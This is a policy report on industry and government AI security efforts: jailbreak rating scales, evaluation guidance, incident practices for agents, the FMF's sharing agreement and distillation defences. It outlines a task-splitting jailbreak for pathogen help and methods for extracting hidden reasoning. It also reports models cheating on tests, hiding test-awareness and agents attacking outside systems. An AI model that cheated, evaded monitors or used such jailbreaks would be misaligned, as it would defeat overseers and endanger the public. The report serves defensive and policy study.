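| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start a largely automated attack with little effort |
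| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a very large budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Raters then combine the severity and likelihood scores into a single rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower that rating.

A jailbreak that gets a model to launch a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, can receive the lowest rating. Criminals can already buy such attacks on the black market or get help from models with weaker safeguards, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. Even if the technique is so well known that it scores three for ease of discovery, the zero keeps the overall rating down. The capability gain score would rise if the model produced a more effective attack than criminals could buy.

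Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, after an incident that temporarily took its model Claude Fable 5 out of service. Its scale has five levels, from zero to four, and uses nearly the same four factors. Anthropic said it wanted to give companies and governments consistent terms for discussing a jailbreak's risks. It illustrated the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been rated as severe, since Anthropic assumed that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

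Anthropic's draft also accounts for the fact that many jailbreaks have no lasting fix. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to correct.

Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the FMF's version. If Anthropic did help, the FMF turned one firm's method into a proposal for six, as its founders intended. The influence would then have run from a member to the FMF, and the other five firms would still have to adopt the method.

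Both drafts depend on a baseline that changes as other companies release models. This helps developers set priorities, since there's little point in rushing to block something that attackers can get elsewhere. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the ratings of other companies' jailbreaks can fall, and those companies could then leave weaknesses open while still rating them correctly.

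The ratings measure what a jailbreak could let someone do, which may differ from the harm it has done. According to Business Standard, Microsoft, an FMF member, says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether an attacker gained unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A rating also cannot provide the deadlines and guarantees that Gleave said were missing. The FMF is taking comments on the scale until December 21, 2026 and has advised people not to rely on it in the meantime, so it is too early to expect any firm to have adopted it.

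### What ten governments agree on

The Network has concentrated on how to measure models' abilities. After its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members agreed on eight points, which appeared the following February in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
- Explain methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work.
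- Match the testing conditions to the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
- Check quality at both the design stage and the results stage, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately, including how testers elicited the model's capabilities.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- Support the results with estimates of uncertainty and with conditions that resemble real use.
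- Consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently in each.

Few evaluators would object to any of these recommendations. The members agreed on how to conduct and report a test, but their list doesn't cover what a developer should do if the result is alarming.

The five questions that members and industry representatives left open are more contentious. The first is whether evaluators should work from a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. The others are what evaluators should prioritise when money and staff are short, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models alone.

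The FMF and the Network differ on some of these questions. The FMF treats threat modelling, its version of a risk model, as the foundation of every capability assessment, while the Network's participants pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk. In its first brief, the FMF told evaluators to test whole systems. The Network agrees that they should, but its members do not think the science has settled how to do it. The groups differ partly because they have different purposes. A government may want to know whether a model is good enough for a hospital or a tax office, which has little to do with weapons.

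Individual institutes have since answered three of the questions, as UK AISI reported in July. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of jailbreaks. This is close to the FMF's advice to publish part of a test and withhold the rest. France's institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision the results could change, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. These papers give the views of individual members, and the Network has not adopted them.

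### The Network's guide to automated tests

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned part of the consensus into detailed instructions. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It is written for evaluators who use existing benchmarks instead of writing new ones.

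An evaluator first identifies the objective, because comparing two models for a customer requires different tests from judging whether a model could help a hacker. The evaluator then defines the construct, the specific ability the test should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately and explain why the chosen tasks fairly represent the ability in real life.

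The Network advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to survey the public ones and read some of the questions themselves instead of trusting the description. A benchmark on which all the leading models score near the maximum can no longer distinguish between them. A small or repetitive set of questions gives unreliable results. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which case its score overstates its ability. The Network also warns that automatic grading can tempt evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they care about. It recommends comparing the machine's grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

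The evaluator then writes a protocol that sets out the questions to use, how to put them to the model and how to score the answers. Scoring should be the same for every model in a comparison, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and give a poor measure of what it can do.

The instructions are most precise on elicitation. Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for early experiments, usually 70 to 80 per cent for trying out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, used only once. The Network considers reusing the same questions for tuning and the final score one of the most common and most damaging mistakes, because the settings may fit those particular questions and work less well on others.

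The rule can make the final score imprecise when a benchmark is small. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for experiments and 150 for tuning, which leaves 46 for the final score. If the model gets half of those right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to separate models of similar ability. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in the experiment and tuning sets is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can hold back a bigger share for the final score.

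Evaluators should also record how many attempts the model had, because some tests count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a one-in-five chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time. Its published score could therefore be 20 or 89 per cent. The higher figure may be the relevant one for security, since an attacker can usually try again.

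The last step is debugging, which the Network recommends doing throughout the test. Models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online, finding solution files that testers left behind, or disabling the checks that would catch a wrong answer. In the same month the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its own evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested, and its output can show no mention of this. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and report any sign that the model recognised the test.

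Much of this comes from the members' existing work. The Network refers readers at nearly every step to NIST AI 800-2, the American agency's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and takes three of its principles for designing a protocol from that document. The advice on dividing the questions follows a British protocol, and the software the Network recommends is British and Singaporean. NIST had already said in February that the eight points reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The Network's document is evidence that ten governments will endorse practices developed by a few of the larger institutes. That could be a real change for a smaller institute starting from nothing.

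The Network wrote the document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, so developers have less reason to change anything because of it. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The closest it comes to security is a request that evaluators record whether safeguards were on and which jailbreaks, if any, they used.

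The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a reliable score but no guidance on whether it is cause for concern. Developers decide that themselves, using the thresholds in their own frameworks. The European Union comes closest to making good measurement compulsory. As the Network notes, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold up outside the test. A developer that meets those standards may be doing so more because of the EU code than because of the Network's guidance. The Network's members plan to agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents.

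### Agents that act without instruction

On October 16, after several agents had attacked outside systems during tests, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. CISA said the practices were particularly for the newest unreleased agents and those with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" is short for super intelligence.

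The agencies defined a category that ordinary cybersecurity lacked, the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or limits. The agent is the source of the incident, whereas in a normal incident the computer system is the target. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an outsider tricks an agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies count the agent as instructed, so the event is not mainly a control incident. The National Law Review listed unauthorised financial transactions and messages to outsiders among the examples, so an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything.

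The practices cover five stages of managing an incident. To prepare, an organisation limits what its agents can reach and rehearses its response. It then assesses the risk before a run, and the run should start only when senior leaders are satisfied with the result. To detect incidents, it defines what each agent may do and tests whether its monitors work. When it responds, it stops the agent, keeps enough evidence to reconstruct events, and has people verify the main facts. During recovery, it shows that the improved controls would have caught the incident and records what risk remains.

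One instruction, which applies only to incidents during training, is for developers to recover in a way that neither strengthens the behaviour that caused the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. A model learns from what happens to it in training, so a careless correction could teach it to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

Reporting is the fifth stage but should happen throughout. The organisation first notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties whose systems the agent only passed through on the way to its target. It shares timelines, transcripts and lessons with them and with other firms involved, such as the suppliers of the model or computing infrastructure. It then meets any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. The agencies also ask organisations to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI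 and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should describe the agent's unsanctioned actions and explain why it took them, which an ordinary break-in report might leave out. Where appropriate, the organisation should also inform the public as early as feasible.

If developers did this, the government would learn about near misses that no law requires anyone to disclose. But the legal fears that already discourage companies from sharing apply here too. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, even though the agencies said they were not giving legal advice. It also points out that the document does not discuss legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court. The prospect of lawsuits could discourage frank reports, but it could also make companies follow the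 other practices more closely, because ignoring them might look careless after an accident.

Industry had some part in the drafting. ExecutiveGov reported that members of a task group in NIST's consortium gave feedback. This is one of the few visible results of the consortium's work. The agencies have not made public which comments they accepted.

Four days earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken a more tentative approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it thinks developers need most urgently. AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It said it did not want to impose requirements, and proposed working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.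 The document is closer to an agenda for writing technical guidance, although Daws (2026) called it technical guidance in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. AISI could also draw on its own experience, having recently disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations.

AI security practice in Britain may not stay voluntary for long. On the day AISI published its agenda, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Developers that expect binding rules have a reason to help AISI write the standards before those rules arrive.

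### Who wrote the guidance and who could check it

The documents differ a good deal in whom they address and in how easily an outsider could tell whether anyone follows them.

| Guidance | Who wrote it | Whom it is for | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF briefs and reports on testing | The FMF, drawing on its member firms' experts | Developers and researchers | Whether a firm has a framework and publishes some of its test questions |
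| FMF jailbreak scale | The FMF, possibly building on Anthropic's draft | Developers and security researchers | Whether different people rate the same jailbreak alike, if they publish ratings |
| The Network's consensus points and best-practice document | Institutes of ten members, relying heavily on NIST | Third-party evaluators | Most steps, if the evaluator publishes a full report |
| US incident practices | NIST, the NSA and CISA, with feedback from a consortium | Organisations that train or test agents | Notices to affected parties and the public |
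| AISI's October agenda | AISI | Developers and standards bodies | Nothing yet |

The advice that is easiest to check is mostly aimed at people other than developers. Anyone can see whether a published evaluation reports uncertainty or how many attempts the model had. The advice that could most improve security is about what happens inside a company, such as whether the people who test a model are independent of those who build it, or whether executives delayed a training run because of the risk. Outsiders would usually learn of these things only if the company told them or an accident led to an investigation.

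No developer appears to have announced that it has adopted any of these documents. This means little for the jailbreak scale, which is still a draft, or for the American guidance from October, which is less than two months old. The FMF reports are older, but they describe what members already do, so a member that followed them fully might have nothing to announce. There would be better evidence that guidance changes what developers do if a company outside the group that wrote it, such as xAI, changed its testing and named the document it was following.

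The jailbreak scale could provide an early test of whether shared practice changes what developers do. Once the FMF finishes revising it, researchers could rate the jailbreaks they report and compare their scores with the company's. They could then track whether companies fix the highest-rated jailbreaks sooner and whether the arguments about severity that Gleave described become less common.

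## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Under a private agreement, members of the FMF share specific findings, such as prompts that defeat one company's safeguards. A developer can act on such a warning from a rival the same day, so the agreement could change practice more directly than any guideline. The guidance the FMF publishes is general. Outsiders can see very little of what members share.

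### The terms

In March 2025, the FMF announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed the agreement. Over the previous year, FMF staff had worked with the firms' experts and lawyers to decide what it should cover and what legal protection it needed. They had also tried out the idea on material that members were publishing anyway, notifying researchers at the other firms when Anthropic described several jailbreaks and when OpenAI released reports on the misuse of its models.

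Members may share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A firm might share who is behind an attack, how they work, or technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

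Firms risk more by sharing some of these kinds of information than others. Describing an outside attacker reveals little about the firm. Reporting a jailbreak reveals a weakness, and reporting a dangerous capability may show competitors how good an unreleased model is. Firms will probably share information about threats most readily and information about capabilities least.

The FMF kept the scope narrow on purpose. It covers severe risks to national security and public safety, so a trick that makes a chatbot insult its users would not qualify. In its May 2026 brief on information sharing, the FMF argued that a narrow scope lets it bring together the teams who build the defences and give them information they can use. The brief also lists nine permitted uses:

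| Permitted use | What a firm that receives information may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust its safety training, for example with artificial examples that address a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures against a specific threat in advance |
| Model evaluations | Improve its safety benchmarks and red-teaming |
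| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Support research and independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Get better at spotting misuse, unauthorised access or abnormal behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Nearly every entry in the FMF's version includes a limit, such as "solely for safety and security purposes". These limits help protect intellectual property, since a firm that reads about a rival's model is not allowed to use what it learns to build a better product. They also keep the exchange close to the technical security data that the antitrust enforcers' 2014 statement covers.

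The FMF says it has built legal and technical systems to provide both protections, but it has not published the agreement. Outsiders therefore don't know who at each company may read a report, how long the company may keep it, or what happens if the company misuses it.

### One jailbreak, from finder to recipient

Suppose a red team at Firm A, a Forum member, finds a way to get the firm's model to help grow a dangerous pathogen. The method is to split the request into twenty harmless-looking laboratory questions and then ask the model to combine its answers.

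Firm A first decides whether to share the technique. The technique clearly qualifies for sharing, because it is a jailbreak and involves biological weapons. But sharing is voluntary, and the FMF has not described a deadline. Firm A might wait until it has protected its own model, or its lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

If Firm A does share, it can send the prompts themselves as well as a description. Firm B, another member, can then try the twenty questions on its own models. If they work, Firm B may write thousands of variations and train its model to refuse them. It may also add the pattern to its filters, look for users who have already tried it, and include the prompts in the tests it runs before each release. Each of these steps falls under one of the nine uses.

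The agreement would not let Firm B's sales staff use the report to tell a hospital that Firm A's chatbot is unsafe, or let Firm B's researchers train their own model on Firm A's transcripts to make it better at biology.

The rules are harder to apply to what people learn from reading shared material. Transcripts of a successful jailbreak show how well Firm A's model answers questions about laboratory work. Firm B's evaluators may read them for a legitimate reason and learn that Firm A is ahead in a field where the two companies compete, which no contract can make them forget. Firm A could protect itself by sending the prompts without the model's answers, but then Firm B would find it harder to judge how dangerous the jailbreak is.

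Firm B probably could not pass the report on to xAI or to a government institute, because the FMF restricts the exchange to its members. Firm A presumably could, since the finding is its own.

Nothing the FMF has published obliges Firm B to respond. Firm B could read the report, decide that its filters are good enough, and never tell Firm A whether the technique worked. Firm A would then not know whether it had found a general weakness in language models or one specific to its own. Firm B could also keep receiving reports without ever contributing one. Economists would expect this free-riding, and the FMF has not described any rule against it.

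### What the FMF says has happened

The FMF first reported results in its *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026. The update said that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, and gave security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols as examples. None of the examples was a dangerous capability in a member's model. A repository would be more useful than a report of a single jailbreak, because a company can run all the attacks in it against each new model and see which still work.

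Members had also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, questions that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask. A vaccine scientist and a terrorist could both want to know how a virus evades the immune system. Refusing such questions frustrates scientists, but answering them may help terrorists. If rival companies set different limits, an attacker can use the most permissive model. The FMF said it had developed documents on emerging practice for what models should answer, along with datasets for testing them.

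In May the FMF wrote that the first year's results were promising and that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In February it had said only that the information supported firms' efforts to improve. The FMF did not publish new evidence for the causal claim it made in May. It did not say in either document how many reports members had exchanged, whether all six had contributed, which weaknesses they had fixed or how long the fixes took.

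The FMF is in a position to know whether the exchange works, and its statements are some evidence that firms are using it. But its members fund and govern it, so it has an interest in describing the agreement as a success. It also has good reason to keep the details secret, since a published jailbreak could help attackers. It could still safely publish aggregate figures, such as the number of reports each year, the share that led a recipient to change something, and the typical time between a warning and a fix.

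The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can be specific when the material is less sensitive. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists $4 million in research grants to 12 recipients and a further $5.2 million or more to 11. It also describes one product of that funding, a 322-question test of whether models can help with practical virology. The page on information sharing gives the date of the agreement and the three categories, but no figures. The report puts the FMF's operating revenue for the 2025 financial year at $3 million, so the exchange probably depends heavily on how much time the companies' own engineers give it.

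Meserole added little about results when he testified to Congress in June 2026. He called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the terms of FMF membership, and said every member had joined it. Most of what he said about sharing concerned the conditions for it. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. He also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones.

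Judging by its *Publications* page, the FMF had published nothing newer about the exchange by September 2026. In February it had said it hoped to share more about the dual-use resources later in the year, but no title on that page mentions them. The work may have continued, because the FMF had also said that some of its resources were too sensitive to release.

The jailbreak scale that followed in November shows that members' security staff can produce joint work. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed, and Anthropic thanked security experts "across member companies". The FMF did not say whether the contributors used jailbreaks shared under the agreement.

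### Distillation

Members' cooperation against adversarial distillation is the best documented use of the exchange, because reporters described it independently and OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

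*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the same news as a public announcement by the three companies and adds that they will report publicly on Chinese attempts at theft. Bloomberg's account is more cautious. It relies on unnamed people for most of the details and does not mention any plan for public reports.

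The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) had explained how the copying works. A copier sends a model many difficult questions in science, mathematics or programming, asks it to show its reasoning, and trains a second model on the questions, reasoning and answers. Companies usually hide most of a model's reasoning from users, so copiers look for indirect ways to get it. They may give the model a chain of reasoning and ask it to correct the mistakes, or have it grade answers and explain its grading in detail. In a more elaborate method, they train a program to tell the two models' answers apart and keep adjusting the copy until the program no longer can.

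People also do all of these things for ordinary reasons. A teacher might ask a model to explain its marking, and a programmer might ask it to criticise some code. The FMF therefore described detection as a significant technical challenge. Pooling the signs that each company sees should make it easier.

In June, according to Legis1's summary, Meserole testified that firms had not had even basic conversations about countering distillation, which suggests much less cooperation than the April report did. Both accounts could be true if firms were exchanging signs of copying but had not discussed a joint response. A company can pass on the network addresses behind a suspicious campaign and leave each rival to decide what to do. If several companies agreed to cut off the same customer, a court might consider that an illegal boycott. Bloomberg's sources said the sharing was limited because companies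 were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

The FMF and its members defend this cooperation on safety grounds, mainly arguing that a copied model lacks the original's safeguards. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that hackers linked to their governments could then use the resulting AI against the United States. If a developer releases the copy openly, criminals can use it without the risk of having their accounts blocked. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that favours government action, makes the national-security case more strongly. It argues that Chinese companies are trying to distil leading American models into competing ones, some of which could have military uses, and that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient.

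American developers also have a clear commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials have estimated that it costs them billions of dollars a year in profit. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which makes the models cheap to use, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need paying customers to help cover their enormous spending on data centres. OpenAI complained to Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

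The usual line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is also partly commercial. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept one kind of distillation by researchers, as long as the researchers aren't trying to compete with the original developer's model. The FMF defines adversarial distillation mainly by covert access and lack of permission. A start-up that secretly copied a leading model to build a harmless homework tool could fall under that definition, even if it added good safeguards. The FMF's list of abilities that copiers want includes general reasoning, which nearly any useful model needs.

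Whether the cooperation makes the public safer depends largely on how much distillation speeds up the release of dangerous models. The loss of the original model's safeguards may matter less, because users can remove a downloadable model's refusals anyway. The larger danger would be that distillation lets a developer build a dangerous model months or years earlier than it otherwise could. The three American companies can count suspicious requests, but Bloomberg noted that they had not shown how much Chinese progress relies on distillation.

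The companies' safety and commercial reasons for blocking a copier mostly lead to the same actions, so their behaviour so far is not enough to tell which one drives them. Knowing which copiers they pursued hardest would reveal more. A company moved mainly by safety would concentrate on attempts to extract skills in biology or hacking and care less about someone copying its style of customer service. The FMF has published no information about which cases its members share.

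It is also unclear how much the exchange added to what the companies were already doing. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its chatbot in 2025. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting its model's abilities. OpenAI and Google also published warnings that month, before Bloomberg reported any sharing. Pooling their information may have helped them identify campaigns sooner, but nobody has published an example.

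Success against copiers is also weak evidence about how well the rest of the agreement works. Each company gains when a rival stops a copier, and a company that reports one reveals no weakness in its safety work beyond the fact that it was targeted. A member warning its competitors about a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model would be stronger evidence of cooperation.

### Companies and governments outside the agreement

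In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up more channels with governments where needed. In May it was still working to include other companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists no update after the May brief, and the FMF has not announced that either kind of sharing has begun.

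Until the agreement covers more companies, a jailbreak that all six members have blocked may still work on other companies' models, and an attacker needs only one capable model that is still vulnerable. But each new member is another company that could leak a report, and the original six may share less with a company whose security they don't trust.

Other groups have proposed their own exchanges. On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, participants would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, and study the causes together. They could then publish tests, detection rules and advice for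 others to reuse. Independent governance would keep any one company from controlling the findings.

SAFE's processes would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, whereas the FMF admits only frontier firms. SAFE would also differ from the FMF's exchange by concentrating on failures, including those in the tools, monitoring and human decisions around a model. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that near misses would be the most valuable reports. An agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news, but its behaviour could warn others who run similar systems. The FMF's agreement might cover such an event as a sign of worrying autonomy, but its published examples do not mention agents that escape a test.

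The alliance announced SAFE as a draft with an open request for proposals, so it is not yet evidence that anyone shares more. Its broad membership could also discourage sharing, because companies may hesitate to describe a serious failure to a large and varied group, a problem the FMF's small membership avoids.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would do more than exchange information. The companies turned to this plan after seeking federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body with US government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

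The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn recounted The Information's reporting in 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and had drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new controls. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

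SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, accredit independent auditors, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some of them doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

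These functions would fill gaps in the FMF's agreement, which lets a company receive a warning and do nothing. Standards that auditors check could serve the same purpose as agreed spending in Gordon and colleagues' simplest model, if companies that failed an audit faced some consequence. The accounts of the plan don't describe one.

SAFA's membership could be a weakness. Its planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers each company to be responsible for its own products. Meta belongs to the FMF, so the exchange may reach it while SAFA does not. Some people in the industry also feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially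 open-model developers, who might have little say in the standards.

李 reports that a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that such bodies solve the underlying problems. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation. Three of the FMF's four founders are now planning a second body with overlapping aims, months after the FMF's director advised Congress to build on existing channels.

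OpenAI publicly confirmed on September 15 that the companies were working on a standards body, but they had not announced its launch by early December 2026. If SAFA begins writing rules on incident reports, a confidential warning between FMF members could trigger the kind of accidental reporting duty that the FMF cautioned against in May.

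## What institutes found in developers' systems, and what was fixed

Developers exchange warnings almost entirely in private, but OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described some of the weaknesses that government institutes found in their products and the changes the companies made. These accounts link particular findings to particular fixes more directly than anything else published about the FMF or the institutes. The Network had no visible part in the work.

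### The agreements

The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

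CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit its current AI policy, and both remain in effect, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and CAISI can run some of them in classified facilities. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so each company decides for itself how to respond to a bad result.

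Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House might require clearance for new models before release. The prospect of compulsory testing may have made voluntary testing more attractive to the companies.

Google DeepMind has let Britain's AISI test its most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In December 2025 they widened the arrangement to cover joint research on monitoring models' reasoning, on chatbots' emotional effects and on the economy. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which DSIT, the government department responsible for AISI, published in full, promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for 36 months. It is voluntary and not legally binding.

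Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026. It will work with CAISI on methods for attacking AI systems to find their faults, including shared datasets, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft and AISI will study dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* also describes the last of these. Microsoft promised to apply the lessons to its products. Neither Microsoft nor Google DeepMind named a weakness that an institute had found.

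Closer partnership could make an institute less willing to embarrass a company. The memorandum with Google DeepMind also covers help with public services, a possible version of Gemini for government departments, and early access to scientific tools for British researchers. When Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could still test its partner objectively, William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer directly. He said that the research agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, concerned future questions more than present models, and involved no payment. The memorandum states that taking part will not help or harm Google when it competes for government contracts. Even with these assurances, AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill.

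### How a test works

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes its testing procedure. AISI starts preparing before it receives a model, because the company may allow little time between handing the model over and releasing it. It writes, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, and drafts the form of the report. Fixing the method early also makes it harder for testers to adjust a test after seeing the results.

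The company then grants access. AISI asked for more than the public gets: a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers. These help AISI assess both what the model could do if its safeguards failed and how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A tester who has only the finished product and receives a refusal learns little about what the model could do without safeguards. Removing safeguards also makes a test more dangerous. For example, OpenAI later disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during an AISI evaluation with their cyber filters switched off.

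Testing goes deeper if early results look worrying. AISI described three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

| Tier | What testers do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Adjust prompts by hand, invent new attacks, and bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

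A company that hands over a model two weeks before launch leaves no time for the deepest tests. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but did not yet know how to show that the results would apply to the final one.

The institute reports its findings privately to the company, ideally before release. The company reproduces the problem, decides how urgent it is and changes the system, and the institute may then attack the new version. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose findings related to national security, and how much of its method to reveal.

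The published memorandum with Google DeepMind contains no rule on who decides what the public learns, and NIST's announcements do not mention one for the American agreements. In practice, institutes publish reports, mostly on what models can do. Companies describe weaknesses in blog posts and in system cards, which are documents released with a new model to explain its tests and risks. The public therefore learns about most weaknesses from the company whose system had them.

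AISI did not think the science was mature enough for its tests to certify that a model was safe. The published cases offer evidence only about its more modest aim of helping developers improve their safeguards.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share access and research. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the joint evaluations that November and December, respectively.

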